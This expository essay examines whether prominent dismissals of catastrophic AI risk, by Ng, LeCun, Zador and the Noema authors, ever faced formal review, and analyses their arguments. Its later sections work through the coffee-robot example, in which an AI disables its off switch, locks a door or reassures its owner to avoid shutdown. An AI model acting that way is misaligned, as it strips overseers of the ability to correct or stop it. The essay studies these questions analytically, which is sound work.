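# Whether Dismissals of Catastrophic AI Risk Have Faced Formal Scientific Review

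## What counts as a dismissal and what counts as review

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI causes deaths or loss of human control on a global scale. Existential risk is the narrower chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers disagree sharply about both. A dismissal is a public claim that the danger is negligible, impossible or not worth attention. Well-known people in the field have made such claims in newspapers, in talks and on social media. A skeptic is anyone who doubts that the risk is serious. Many skeptics don't dismiss the risk, but doubt one argument for it or leave the question open.

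Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) observe in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that academics have argued at length, in scholarly work and in public, that AI poses an existential risk. Criticism of this view appears often in opinion pieces, interviews and social media, but they found "hardly any scholarly publications" that develop it rigorously. If they are right, some very confident statements about AI have never gone through formal review. Formal review here means a set procedure in which qualified critics examine a claim's evidence and reasoning, and their verdict has consequences. Determining whether a dismissal has been reviewed in this sense requires looking at the particular case, including exactly what the skeptic claimed and what sort of criticism the claim then met.

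### The case for the risk

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, carefully sets out the case for catastrophic risk in six premises about what will happen by 2070. (1) It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, and that make plans with a fair grasp of how power over people would help those plans. (2) There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them. (3) Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy. (4) Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage. (5) Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. (6) That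 loss will be an existential catastrophe. Each premise assumes the ones before it, so the probability that all six hold is the product of six conditional probabilities. Carlsmith put it at about 5% in April 2021, calling the figure "highly-unstable", and at more than 10% in a note of May 2022.

The fourth premise relies heavily on instrumental convergence, the thesis that many final goals give an agent reason to survive and to gain resources. For example, a system cannot finish any task once it has been switched off. Many versions of the case also rely on an intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-reinforcing growth in AI ability as AI improves AI. Carlsmith emphasizes this less, so even a decisive objection to runaway self-improvement would leave most of the six premises unaffected.

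AI could also contribute to a catastrophe without having goals of its own. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish the danger of AI pursuing goals that conflict with human interests from the danger of accidents and misuse, such as someone using AI to design a pathogen. They cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers used a system built to find medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. A skeptic who discusses only machines taking over has not addressed accidents or misuse.

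### Three claims that sound alike

"This argument for the risk fails" is a claim about one piece of reasoning. "There is no good evidence of the risk" is a claim about everything anyone has put forward so far. "The risk is negligible" is a claim about the world, and it amounts to a very low probability estimate.

People easily move between criticizing the evidence for catastrophic AI risk and estimating its probability. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told *El País* in April 2024 that the idea of AI systems getting out of control and destroying humanity is "very unlikely and speculative". Her phrase combines an estimate of the odds with a criticism of the evidence, and someone could accept either one without the other.

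In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021), published in the journal *Ratio*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon examined an argument for existential risk from AI that has two premises. The first is that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans across most kinds of mental work, is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. They concluded that both premises are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each, in which case the conclusion does not follow. Even if they are right, this shows only that this particular argument fails. They wrote that they "could well be wrong somewhere", that there might be another argument they had not considered, and that the size of the possible loss makes the risk worth investigating. They also allowed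 that highly capable AI short of superintelligence could do significant damage if people design or use it badly, and that this might be a catastrophic risk.

An argument for catastrophic AI risk can fail because there is no danger or because nobody has yet put the argument well, so concluding that the risk is "negligible" takes more premises. Missing evidence lowers the odds only to the extent that evidence would have turned up by now if the danger were real, which is hard to judge for systems that nobody has built.

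*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) helps show what positive support for a dismissal might look like. It lists four ways humanity could survive: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying us, or people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would. If each has a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. Lowering that to one in ten thousand requires a 90% chance for each. A skeptic need not accept the list, since a fifth way to survive would lower the figure and the paper considers a period of a few thousand years. Whether skeptics bear the burden of proof is also disputed. But anyone who puts the risk near zero must be very confident in at least one way to survive, or fairly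 confident in several, and needs some basis for that confidence.

### Why criticism matters

An argument's soundness doesn't depend on where it appears, so a social media post can be right even if no one has reviewed it. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), the philosopher of science Helen Longino offers an answer to why review still matters.

According to Wray (1999), in *A Defense of Longino's Social Epistemology*, Longino holds that a fact counts as evidence for a hypothesis only in light of a background assumption that connects the two, so scientists can cite the same data for rival theories. For example, two researchers might watch a chatbot fail at a puzzle, and one might infer that dangerous AI is far off. The other would not, if she assumes that such failures disappear in larger models. Tracing these assumptions back far enough leads to some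 that nobody has evidence for. A person working alone is unlikely to notice which of these are mere preference, so Longino's remedy is criticism from people who may not share them.

Not just any criticism will do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), which its publishers revised in 2025, Longino sets four conditions for a community:

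1. It has recognized venues for criticism. A journal, a conference, a commentary forum or an expert panel can serve.
2. There is uptake. Over time, what members believe shifts in a way that is sensitive to the criticism. For a single claim, uptake means that its author answers the criticism or changes the claim.
3. The standards are public, so that author and critic can appeal to the same ones.
4. Intellectual authority is equal, but the equality is "tempered". Any perspective starts with some capacity to contribute, and people can lose equal standing if they fail to engage with criticism or respond to it.

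Under the fourth condition, anyone who ignores serious critics loses standing, including famous researchers and people who warn of catastrophe.

It is also the condition that philosophers have attacked most directly. Alvin Goldman argued in 1995 that Longino undermines the condition by limiting the equality to "qualified practitioners" without explaining who qualifies. Kitcher (2002), in *The Third Way*, likes the democratic ideal but finds it "very sketchy" and sees no worked-out answer to the problem of giving the uninformed a vote. Wray had already replied to Goldman that the condition is meant to ensure that a consensus comes from critical dialogue among all relevant perspectives, and not from political or economic power or the exclusion of dissenters. This reply explains the purpose of the equality but not who is qualified, and to that extent the objection stands. Nobody doubts that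 the prominent machine learning researchers who dismiss AI risk know machine learning, but it is harder to say which critics they ought to answer, since the subject also draws on philosophy, computer security and forecasting.

In *Why Should We Trust Science?*, an excerpt from a 2019 book, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes reaches a related view. People trust a plumber with their pipes because she has the training and the track record, but they would not ask her to do a nurse's work. Scientists likewise earn trust through sustained engagement with the part of the world they study, and they should show restraint outside it. (Building neural networks is close to the question of what future AI will do to the world, but it is not the same subject.) Oreskes's second reason for trusting science is that it is social. Referees, workshop audiences and colleagues who try to use a published result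 can all question it, so no one person's judgment or bias prevails. She therefore gauges scientific consensus from the peer-reviewed literature and not from the popular press or social media. She also thinks that money from an interested party may justify closer scrutiny, which would apply to people on both sides of the AI debate, since AI companies have employed both.

### What each kind of review can test

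Op-ed editing is the weakest check. An opinion editor asks whether a piece is timely, clear and free of obvious factual errors, and can reject it. Few editors could judge a technical claim about how neural networks learn, and they seldom ask for methods or data. An op-ed still gets more scrutiny than a talk or a social media post, because nobody can reject a post before it appears.

In journal and conference peer review, referees screen papers for competent and appropriate methods, originality and significance, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They can insist on a missing step or recommend rejection. A position paper argues for a view instead of reporting a new result, so there may be no method to check, and referees then judge whether the reasoning is coherent and worth reading. Usually a handful of people do this in private, before publication.

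In open peer commentary, a journal prints criticisms of a paper and then the authors' answer. The journal *Philosophy of AI* did this with the four survival stories. Cappelen and colleagues published responses to named critics, including Rory Svarc, who wrote *Defending Alignment*. They argued, for example, that humans may be unable to deter vastly more powerful AIs. Commentators can question premises that two or three referees happen to share, and readers can see which points the authors answered. Commentators cannot stop publication, but their criticism can damage an author's reputation.

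For an expert assessment report, a government or an academy appoints a panel to weigh a whole literature, and outside reviewers usually comment on drafts. The panel can ask whether the rest of the evidence agrees with a claim, which the referee of a single paper cannot settle. Oreskes notes that the US National Academy of Sciences looks for panelists with a range of viewpoints, an approach that scholars have called the "balancing of bias". But the philosopher Miriam Solomon, who studied the consensus conferences of the US National Institutes of Health, found that they tended to take place after researchers had already come to agree, and that they served more to inform outsiders than to resolve disputes. On a question as disputed as AI risk, a panel may be able to do little more than set out the disagreement fairly.

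Scored forecasts come last because the outcome tests them, with no need for an expert's opinion. A forecaster gives a probability that an event will happen by a certain date, and the forecast is scored when that date arrives. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. This rule heavily penalizes misplaced confidence. If the event happens, a forecast of 1% scores 0.98 and a forecast of 30% scores 0.49. If it does not, they score 0.0001 and 0.09. No one would be alive to score a correct forecast of extinction, and a single uneventful decade barely distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 10%. In practice, scoring works for nearer-term questions, such as what AI will be able to do by a given year, and applying those results to catastrophe requires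 a further inference. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly so that many readers could expect to live to see the premises confirmed or falsified.

This order ranks procedures by what they can test, and a particular op-ed may well be better than a particular journal article. The order also matches the differences between skeptical claims. A good referee can judge whether one argument for the risk fails, but judging whether there is any good evidence of the risk takes people who have surveyed the evidence. The claim that the risk is negligible is a forecast, and the most direct way to test it is to check how it, or at least its author's forecasts on related questions, turned out. So a skeptic can publish a well-refereed paper against one argument and then tell an interviewer that the risk is negligible, even though the referees examined nothing that bears on that forecast.

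Even where peer review suits a claim, passing it does not prove the claim true. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism passed review, and others took 12 years to debunk it. Researchers attempt replications less often than outsiders suppose, and contradicted results remain in the literature. Scholars of peer review have documented referees who disagree with one another, favour prestige, seek confirmation of their own views and resist unfamiliar ideas. Resistance to unfamiliar ideas could keep out a good skeptical paper as easily as a good alarming one, so the lack of a reviewed paper is not evidence against a view either. When the social scientist Jon Krosnick challenged Oreskes with examples of papers that nobody could reproduce, she answered that trust belongs to a body of work by a diverse and self-critical community and never to one paper,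 according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's notice of her book.

Review leaves a record that outsiders can check, and they can look for the same kind of record behind a remark in an interview. It shows who could have rejected the claim before it reached the public, what evidence its author stated, who criticized it and with what expertise, and whether the author answered the critics or changed the claim.

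## Where the best-known dismissals were published

Three lists of skeptical writing about AI risk offer a rough test of Swoboda and colleagues' impression that such writing seldom reaches scholarly venues. The longest comes from Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), a survey with 139 references. Grace's *List of sources arguing against existential risk from AI* (2022), which the research group AI Impacts put online, has only five entries. The third list consists of the sources that Swoboda and colleagues quote for the popular arguments they analyze.

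The table counts the entries in which a machine learning researcher doubts the risk or objects to the attention it gets. "Machine learning researcher" is a loose term here that includes people from neighbouring parts of AI, such as robotics, and the heads of corporate AI labs. It excludes philosophers, as well as researchers who work on reducing the risk, even if a compiler quotes them for an optimistic remark.

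| Where the entry appeared | Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy | Grace | Swoboda and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Op-ed or magazine essay | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Blog or newsletter | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Interview or press report | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Talk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preprint | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewed paper | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Book or commissioned report | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 1 | 6 |

The lists contain 37 separate items, counting only once an op-ed by Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador that is on two of them. Of these, 33 are op-eds, blog posts, interviews or press reports, including op-eds by Oren Etzioni in *MIT Technology Review*, Richard Socher in *Fortune* and Toby Walsh in *WIRED*. The one preprint is Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The one reviewed paper, if the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* counts as refereed, is a 2015 essay by Ben Goertzel, who works on AGI.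 It mostly discusses other people's books. Talks are on the lists only through press coverage. For example, Timnit Gebru's remarks at the RightsCon conference in June 2023 come from a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

These totals depend on whose writing is counted. Eray Özkural wrote four of the nine blog posts, and including the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden would add two op-eds. Leaving out Özkural's posts or including Boden would not change the number of reviewed papers.

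The survey cites refereed skeptical articles in *Minds and Machines*, *Information* and *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*, written by people outside machine learning.

### Who made the lists

None of the compilers tried to take a fair sample. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy sort skeptical views "by the type of mistaken thinking involved" and conclude that unchecked skepticism threatens humanity's long-term flourishing. In an earlier survey, *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Yampolskiy compared denial of AI risk to denial of climate change. Compilers who set out to refute a view may well collect its most quotable versions, which are more likely to appear in *WIRED* than in a journal. The references with dates in these compilations also stop at 2021, before ChatGPT set off the public argument about extinction.

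Grace marks her page as incomplete, and a list with only one entry by a machine learning researcher proves very little. The third list is also weak evidence, because Swoboda and colleagues set out to reconstruct arguments from popular media and would have drawn their sources from there whatever the journals contained. One of Swoboda's co-authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

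A list by a skeptic is a useful check on all three. In *A Contra AI FOOM Reading List*, Vinding (2017) collected arguments against a very fast intelligence explosion ("FOOM" in slang), and he kept adding to them until November 2023. Most of his entries are also blog posts, essays and videos, but he includes one piece that the other lists omit, *Ethical Guidelines for a Superintelligence* by the AI researcher Ernest Davis. It is a review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2015. Judging by these lists, reviewed papers are rare among the well-known skeptical pieces, though there may be some that none of the lists include.

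Vinding also offers an innocent explanation for the pattern, which is that people who think the danger is remote prefer to write books about whatever they think matters more and give this subject an essay or a few blog posts. That seems plausible for many of the people on these lists. It explains why their claims went unreviewed, but it gives no extra reason to believe them.

### Andrew Ng, 2015 to 2026

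Andrew Ng taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu. His best-known remark on AI risk comes from *The case against killer robots* (Splinter), an interview for the news site Fusion that Robohub (2015) posted on 27 February. Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Overpopulation there might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, he said, but nobody could work on it productively yet.

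He gave Splinter two reasons. First, he saw no path from the software of the day to software that turns evil, and most of the people he talked to did not think they were on the way to sentient machines. Second, he thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms. Translation systems had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than any person could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people did, so he inferred that humans learn in some other way.

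The translation example is evidence that the methods of 2015 learned inefficiently, but it is weak evidence of how long better methods would take. Ng's estimate was "maybe hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands of years", followed by "I don't know". The point about sentience does not address the usual case for the risk. Carlsmith's six premises, for instance, require systems that plan and seek power, and do not mention consciousness or malice.

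In 2015, Andrew Ng used his Mars comparison to explain his own choice of work, but he later offered it as advice to everyone. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he told an industry conference in March 2016 that "worrying about killer robots today" was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He said much the same at Stanford's business school, and added that hype about evil AI was drawing attention away from the jobs that AI would displace (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017).

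The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote a direct reply to Ng, quoted by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy. He pointed out that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but people are already spending huge sums on making AI more capable. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there. A referee might have made this kind of criticism to Ng in 2015. It challenges the assumption that the work can wait because the problem is distant, and it doesn't depend on predicting when the problem will arrive.

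Ng returned to the subject in June 2023 with a letter in his own newsletter, Ng (2023), *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*. He was replying to a statement, released a week earlier by the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whom Ng said he really respected. He wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction", and contrasted this with benefits such as better healthcare and safer cars.

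Ng cited other commentators in support. Chris Manning had said that a large, quiet majority in AI did not share the fears. Emily Bender had called talk of doom a distraction from harms such as discrimination and surveillance, and Matteo Wong had argued much the same in *The Atlantic*. The investor Marc Andreessen had argued that every new technology sets off a moral panic. Ng also pointed readers to a website that records old fears about elevators, cars and recorded sound.

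None of this is much evidence about extinction. A survey could test the claim about a quiet majority, but Ng cites none. The distraction argument concerns how regulators should spend their time, and it could be right even if the risk were large. The history of panics includes only false alarms and leaves out the warnings that turned out to be correct, so it cannot show how often new technologies live up to people's fears.

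The letter is also more open than its title. Ng wrote that he felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind. He was speaking with people who might explain the risk to him, asked readers to suggest others, and said he would report back. That comes closer to inviting criticism than most op-eds do, but Ng would choose whom to consult, and nobody else could block or change what he published.

Ng's latest statement is much firmer. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, reported on 17 September that Ng had dismissed the warnings as science fiction and as publicity intended to influence regulators. In 2023, the year of the open-minded letter, he had already said as much at a forum in the US Senate. Companies may have reasons to talk up the danger, but their motives don't make it smaller, and Bengio, whose name Ng singled out in 2023, is an academic.

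Over eleven years, Ng has said that AI catastrophe is too distant a problem to work on, that he can't see how it would happen, and that it is fiction. He made the first two claims in interviews, on stage and in a newsletter, and the third in testimony invited by senators, which is not peer-reviewed.

### The Noema essay

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023), published in the magazine *Noema* that July, also responded to the Center for AI Safety's statement, with a much fuller argument. Blake Richards, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar are academics at Mila, the AI institute in Quebec, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google.

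They first dispute the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones, arguing that intelligence does not decide such events. In the Late Devonian, they note, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and helped cause a mass extinction that removed three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. They say that when one species does eliminate another, it does so by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consumption, or by altering the climate or habitat.

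They then argue that AI currently does none of these. People supply AI with its energy, chips and networks, so a superintelligence would presumably want to preserve humans. It can't hunt anyone unless somebody gives it control of weapons. Its carbon emissions are small compared with those of construction and transport, and people decide how many data centers to build. Before any of this changed, humans would pass several "checkpoints", such as the full automation of mining, shipping and chip-making, where they could see the danger coming and step in.

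The essay is careful about biology and weakens the crude argument from evolution, but it does less to weaken the main case for the risk. A list of how past extinctions happened can't rule out a new cause, as the plants of the Devonian once were. The argument that AI depends on people also has a time limit. Richards and colleagues acknowledge that if machines ran the whole supply chain, a superintelligence might decide that humans were superfluous. Until then, an AI that needs people has a reason to wait, but not necessarily a reason to be friendly. Much therefore depends on how far off full automation is. They say robotics is advancing far more slowly than AI and probably will continue to, because software can be copied almost instantly and hardware can't. Their reason is sensible, but they give no measurements, and a referee would probably have asked for some.

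They also compare worry about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. If a loss is infinite, any probability above zero makes the expected loss infinite, and the risk outweighs every other problem. They say people don't set priorities this way, and point to how little the world spends on deflecting asteroids. The objection works against someone who relies on a minute probability. Carlsmith's estimate was far larger, so using the objection against him assumes that the probability is minute, which is what they need to show. The asteroid comparison is also difficult, because astronomers can estimate the rate of impacts from craters and sky surveys, and nobody has such a record for AI.

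Richards and colleagues claim less than their title suggests. They call extinction by a rogue superintelligence "extremely unlikely" but "not an impossibility", and they accept that flawed AI in, for example, a nuclear weapons system could kill millions of people. They want some research on extinction to continue but reject making the risk a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, because attention and money are finite. They also concede more than Ng did in 2015, including that AI had already passed human performance at many tasks and would soon do so at many more. The essay is specific enough that a journal could have sent it to referees in evolutionary biology, robotics and decision theory, and they would have had plenty to check.

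### Unreviewed writing on both sides

People who warn of catastrophe also publish a great deal without review. AI Impacts' *List of sources arguing for existential risk from AI* (2022), which Grace compiled as a companion to her skeptical list, has 19 entries. Eight are blog posts or forum discussions, four are books, four are preprints, and the rest are a book chapter, a draft report and a magazine article. One of the preprints, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, had also passed review at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The list isn't limited to machine learning researchers, so its figures aren't exactly comparable with those in the table, but the general pattern is similar.

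Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in the journal *AI and Ethics*, make the same observation about the whole debate. They credit it to an older survey by Kaj Sotala and Yampolskiy, who found that blogs, books, commentaries and other unreviewed publications dominated the discussion. They therefore studied only reviewed work, expecting the standards of the two big citation databases, Scopus and Web of Science, to ensure careful argument.

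The three authors searched Scopus and Web of Science on 27 September 2024 for papers that mentioned AI together with terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" or "rogue AI". They found 159 records in Scopus and 74 in Web of Science, 233 in total. They removed 45 duplicates, which left 188, and narrowed these to 110 by reading the abstracts. At least two of them read each remaining paper and coded how it defined AI, how it handled time and probability, and what social and material conditions it assumed. During this stage they dropped another 29 papers that didn't meet the criteria, which left 81.

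They found the papers disappointing, with bold and often unsubstantiated claims. Many compared machines with humans loosely or moved from AI to AGI without defining AGI. A considerable share tied the loss of control to consciousness or sentience without showing how a machine would acquire either. Numerical forecasts were very common. One author put the chance of AGI within a few years at 5%, and another argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Almost nobody discussed the chips, energy, money and politics that such a future would depend on. The exceptions were mostly skeptics, including the philosopher David Thorstad, who pointed to the physical limits on shrinking transistors.

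A number of reviewed papers discuss the risk, but passing review did not make them rigorous. Skeptics were a small minority in this collection. Bareis and colleagues write that critical voices "seem to publish elsewhere", and they count this as a limitation of their study because the databases do not cover every journal. Their search terms may have added to the imbalance, since a researcher who thinks extinction is not worth serious attention has little reason to write a paper with "existential risk" in it.

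Their verdict on quality also deserves some caution. They report that "many" papers had a given fault but seldom say how many, so a reader can't tell whether unsupported claims were in 20 of the 81 or in 70. They also started with the view that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms, and they describe Bostrom as a controversial academic who helps to spread alarmist claims. Their peer-reviewed paper even names Andreessen among the people who moved existential risk to the center of US policymaking, although he is the investor Ng had cited for calling such fears a moral panic.

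## Yann LeCun's claim that machines will not seek power

Yann LeCun has said for years that machines will have no drive to take over the world. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks. In September 2019, while a senior AI scientist at Facebook, he made the argument with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in a Scientific American op-ed, *Don't Fear the Terminator*. Critics responded on Facebook, and LeCun replied to them. Other researchers later stated the disputed point as a theorem, which passed peer review.

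### The argument from evolution

LeCun and Zador think people fear a takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The two went together in human history because our ancestors were often violent primates, and intelligence helped them rise in the group and reproduce. But intelligence, they write, is only the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and doesn't supply the goal itself. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it. AI systems, they argue, didn't go through natural selection and never needed that instinct, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

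LeCun and Zador draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear dominance hierarchy. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Males of both species do fight over females, which LeCun and Zador take as a sign that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a clever machine must become a tyrant because clever apes did. It is a much weaker answer to instrumental convergence, which Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom had set out years earlier and which the two authors do not mention. Evolution gave animals one reason to stay alive, but it doesn't follow that nothing else, such as unfinished work, could give a machine a reason. The elephants and orangutans don't help with this, because they show only that clever animals need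 not dominate their own kind. (LeCun and Zador's premise that intelligence leaves the goal open is also close to the orthogonality thesis, which people who warn of catastrophe rely on themselves.)

LeCun and Zador dismiss less than the title of their op-ed suggests. They reject the risk that people will lose control of AI, but they leave room for a catastrophe that people cause on purpose. They expect that people will almost certainly use AI in weapons, and they say that at worst armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war, though they insist the robots would remain under human command.

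*Scientific American* ran the piece on a blog network it has since closed, and the page has a notice that the views are the author's own. The more serious criticism of the piece came from readers.

### The coffee robot

LeCun posted the op-ed on Facebook, and the debate in the comments is transcribed in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A commenter named Elliot Olds wrote that an AI told to make as much money as possible in the stock market would resist shutdown because shutdown would interfere with that goal. He added that he had never seen LeCun address this point directly.

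Stuart Russell then gave a simpler example. A robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, even if the chance is small, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button, even though nobody has given the robot hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation".

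He framed it as a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards. The world is in one of a set of states, the agent picks an action that leads to a new state, and each state brings some reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward in the long run.

Bengio asked LeCun for a response, and LeCun gave five.

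1. Once the robot has brought the coffee, its reason to preserve itself disappears, and you can turn it off.
2. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent, very powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguard terms in it.
3. Only someone rather incompetent would leave out a way of adding new terms when the machine misbehaves in a way nobody foresaw. People have education and laws for this purpose.
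4. Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, which remains open to physical attack. A virus is far less intelligent than you are and can still kill you.
5. A second machine, built only to neutralize the rogue one, would win every time with similar computing resources, because specialized machines beat general ones.

LeCun's point about delivered coffee holds for fetching coffee, but not for a job with no natural end, such as Olds's trading system, and people may need the off switch most while the job is still running. His point about a guardian machine needs evidence he did not offer, because "every time" is a strong claim about contests between machines that do not exist. Russell found the idea terrifying. Bengio took Russell to mean that armed guardians could also have badly chosen goals, and LeCun replied that he meant something like a police force with authority only over AI systems.

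Safeguard terms are the most important of the five, and a little arithmetic shows what they can do.

### What a penalty buys

Suppose the robot earns 1 point for fetching coffee and faces a 10% chance that someone switches it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9 points. If it disables the switch, it loses *c* points but is certain to get the coffee, so it scores 1 − *c*. Disabling the switch therefore gives the higher expected score whenever *c* is less than 0.1.

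In Russell's version the cost, *c*, is zero, so the smallest chance of a shutdown is enough. Zador objected that the cost would be high, because people would retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. Unless the robot is omnipotent, he wrote, killing humans is hardly ever the best plan. Russell replied that this was like denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because the answer would be different if one of the 2s were a 3. Each was right for the value of *c* he assumed.

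LeCun's safeguard penalizes the robot for disabling the switch. With a penalty of 0.2, even a robot that could otherwise disable it without losing any reward would get only 0.8, so it leaves the switch alone. LeCun compared Russell's worry to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true, but nobody would leave out the brakes. He is completely right in this small model.

A penalty that works for coffee can fail when the job matters more or when someone is reaching for the switch. With a chance *p* of a shutdown, a job worth *R* and a penalty *k*, the robot gains by disabling the switch whenever *p* × *R* is greater than *c* + *k*. If the owner has grown suspicious and the chance of a shutdown is 30%, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.7, while disabling it is worth 0.8 if *c* is zero. If the chance stays at 10% but the job is worth 10 points, leaving the switch alone is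 worth 9 and disabling it is worth 9.8.

A penalty of a million points would take care of both cases, but the designer must still define what the penalty is for. A robot penalized only for touching the switch could lock the door to the room, or persuade its owner that all is well, without losing any points. Zador suggested, as a harmless alternative to killing people, that a robot might put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell pointed out that this is one of the things he and others are trying to prevent. The designer could penalize anything that makes a shutdown less likely, but that would also penalize making good coffee, because owners are less likely to shut down a robot that does its job well.

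LeCun and Russell agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether people can write such terms for every case that matters, or at least fix the omissions in time.

### Where the argument on Facebook ended

Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher in the thread, asked why anyone would build machines that don't share our values. "That's what we are doing, all the time," Russell replied, citing social media systems that maximize clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, because a company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. To LeCun it was unremarkable, because the company had corrected the side effects after they appeared.

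The Facebook example supports both LeCun and Russell. It shows that capable engineers do choose bad objectives for powerful systems, so "unbelievably stupid" seems to be the wrong explanation. It also shows that engineers can replace those objectives. But Facebook's software could not plan to prevent its own correction, and Russell's argument is about systems that can.

LeCun's other model was law, which societies have long used to shape the objectives of corporations and governments. He called these superhuman entities, and expected machines' objectives to be much easier to shape because engineers can change them directly. He admitted that laws sometimes fail, and called such failures a far more immediate existential threat than AI. He also wrote that existential threats have to be explicitly designed, and Russell asked in response whether anyone had designed climate change.

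Bengio said the dispute was about whether people can handle the mismatch between what they want and what they tell a machine to do. He wrote that it was not clear they could, but that it was reasonable to think they would learn. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and Russell was not. The figure was Bengio's, and LeCun did not adopt it, but people might agree on the odds and still disagree about what to do. Bengio also worried that someone greedy for power might deliberately release a dangerous system, which no safeguard in a well-meaning company's software would prevent.

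LeCun ended by listing points he thought both sides could accept: nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be open to change, people must change them whenever bad effects appear, and small adjustments should be easy to train, much as one educates a child. He thought the remaining disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building a very powerful, unmodifiable system with a bad objective, and he denied that this risk was high.

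This claim is narrower than the op-ed's, and he reached it by answering critics, which counts as uptake. The critics were also well qualified. But nobody had the job of deciding whether his answers were good enough, and he gave himself a way to set the criticism aside. He wrote that they were "arguing about the sex of angels" until someone had the beginnings of a design for autonomous, intelligent machines.

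### The design of 2022

Three years later, LeCun published *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a position paper that describes a design for a machine that can predict the results of its actions and plan ahead. He invited criticism by posting it on OpenReview, a website where many conferences run their reviews and readers can discuss papers in public. Readers left about a dozen comments early on, but no editor or referee had the power to reject the paper.

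The part that matters for safety is the "intrinsic cost" module, which takes the perceived or predicted state of the world and produces a single number for how uncomfortable that state is. The machine chooses actions that keep this number low over the long run. A separate trainable critic learns to predict future discomfort. LeCun suggests that the intrinsic cost could include something like pain, hunger (a low battery) and curiosity, and social drives such as finding human company rewarding and human pain unpleasant. He says the module must be immutable, closed to learning and outside modification, so that the machine's behaviour cannot drift.

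The most detailed criticism on this point is a blog post by the safety researcher Byrnes (2023), *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Byrnes quotes everything specific that LeCun's paper says about the module, which comes to a few paragraphs. LeCun gives no code for the module and no technical argument that a machine built this way would be kind or easy to control, although he has said that it would be.

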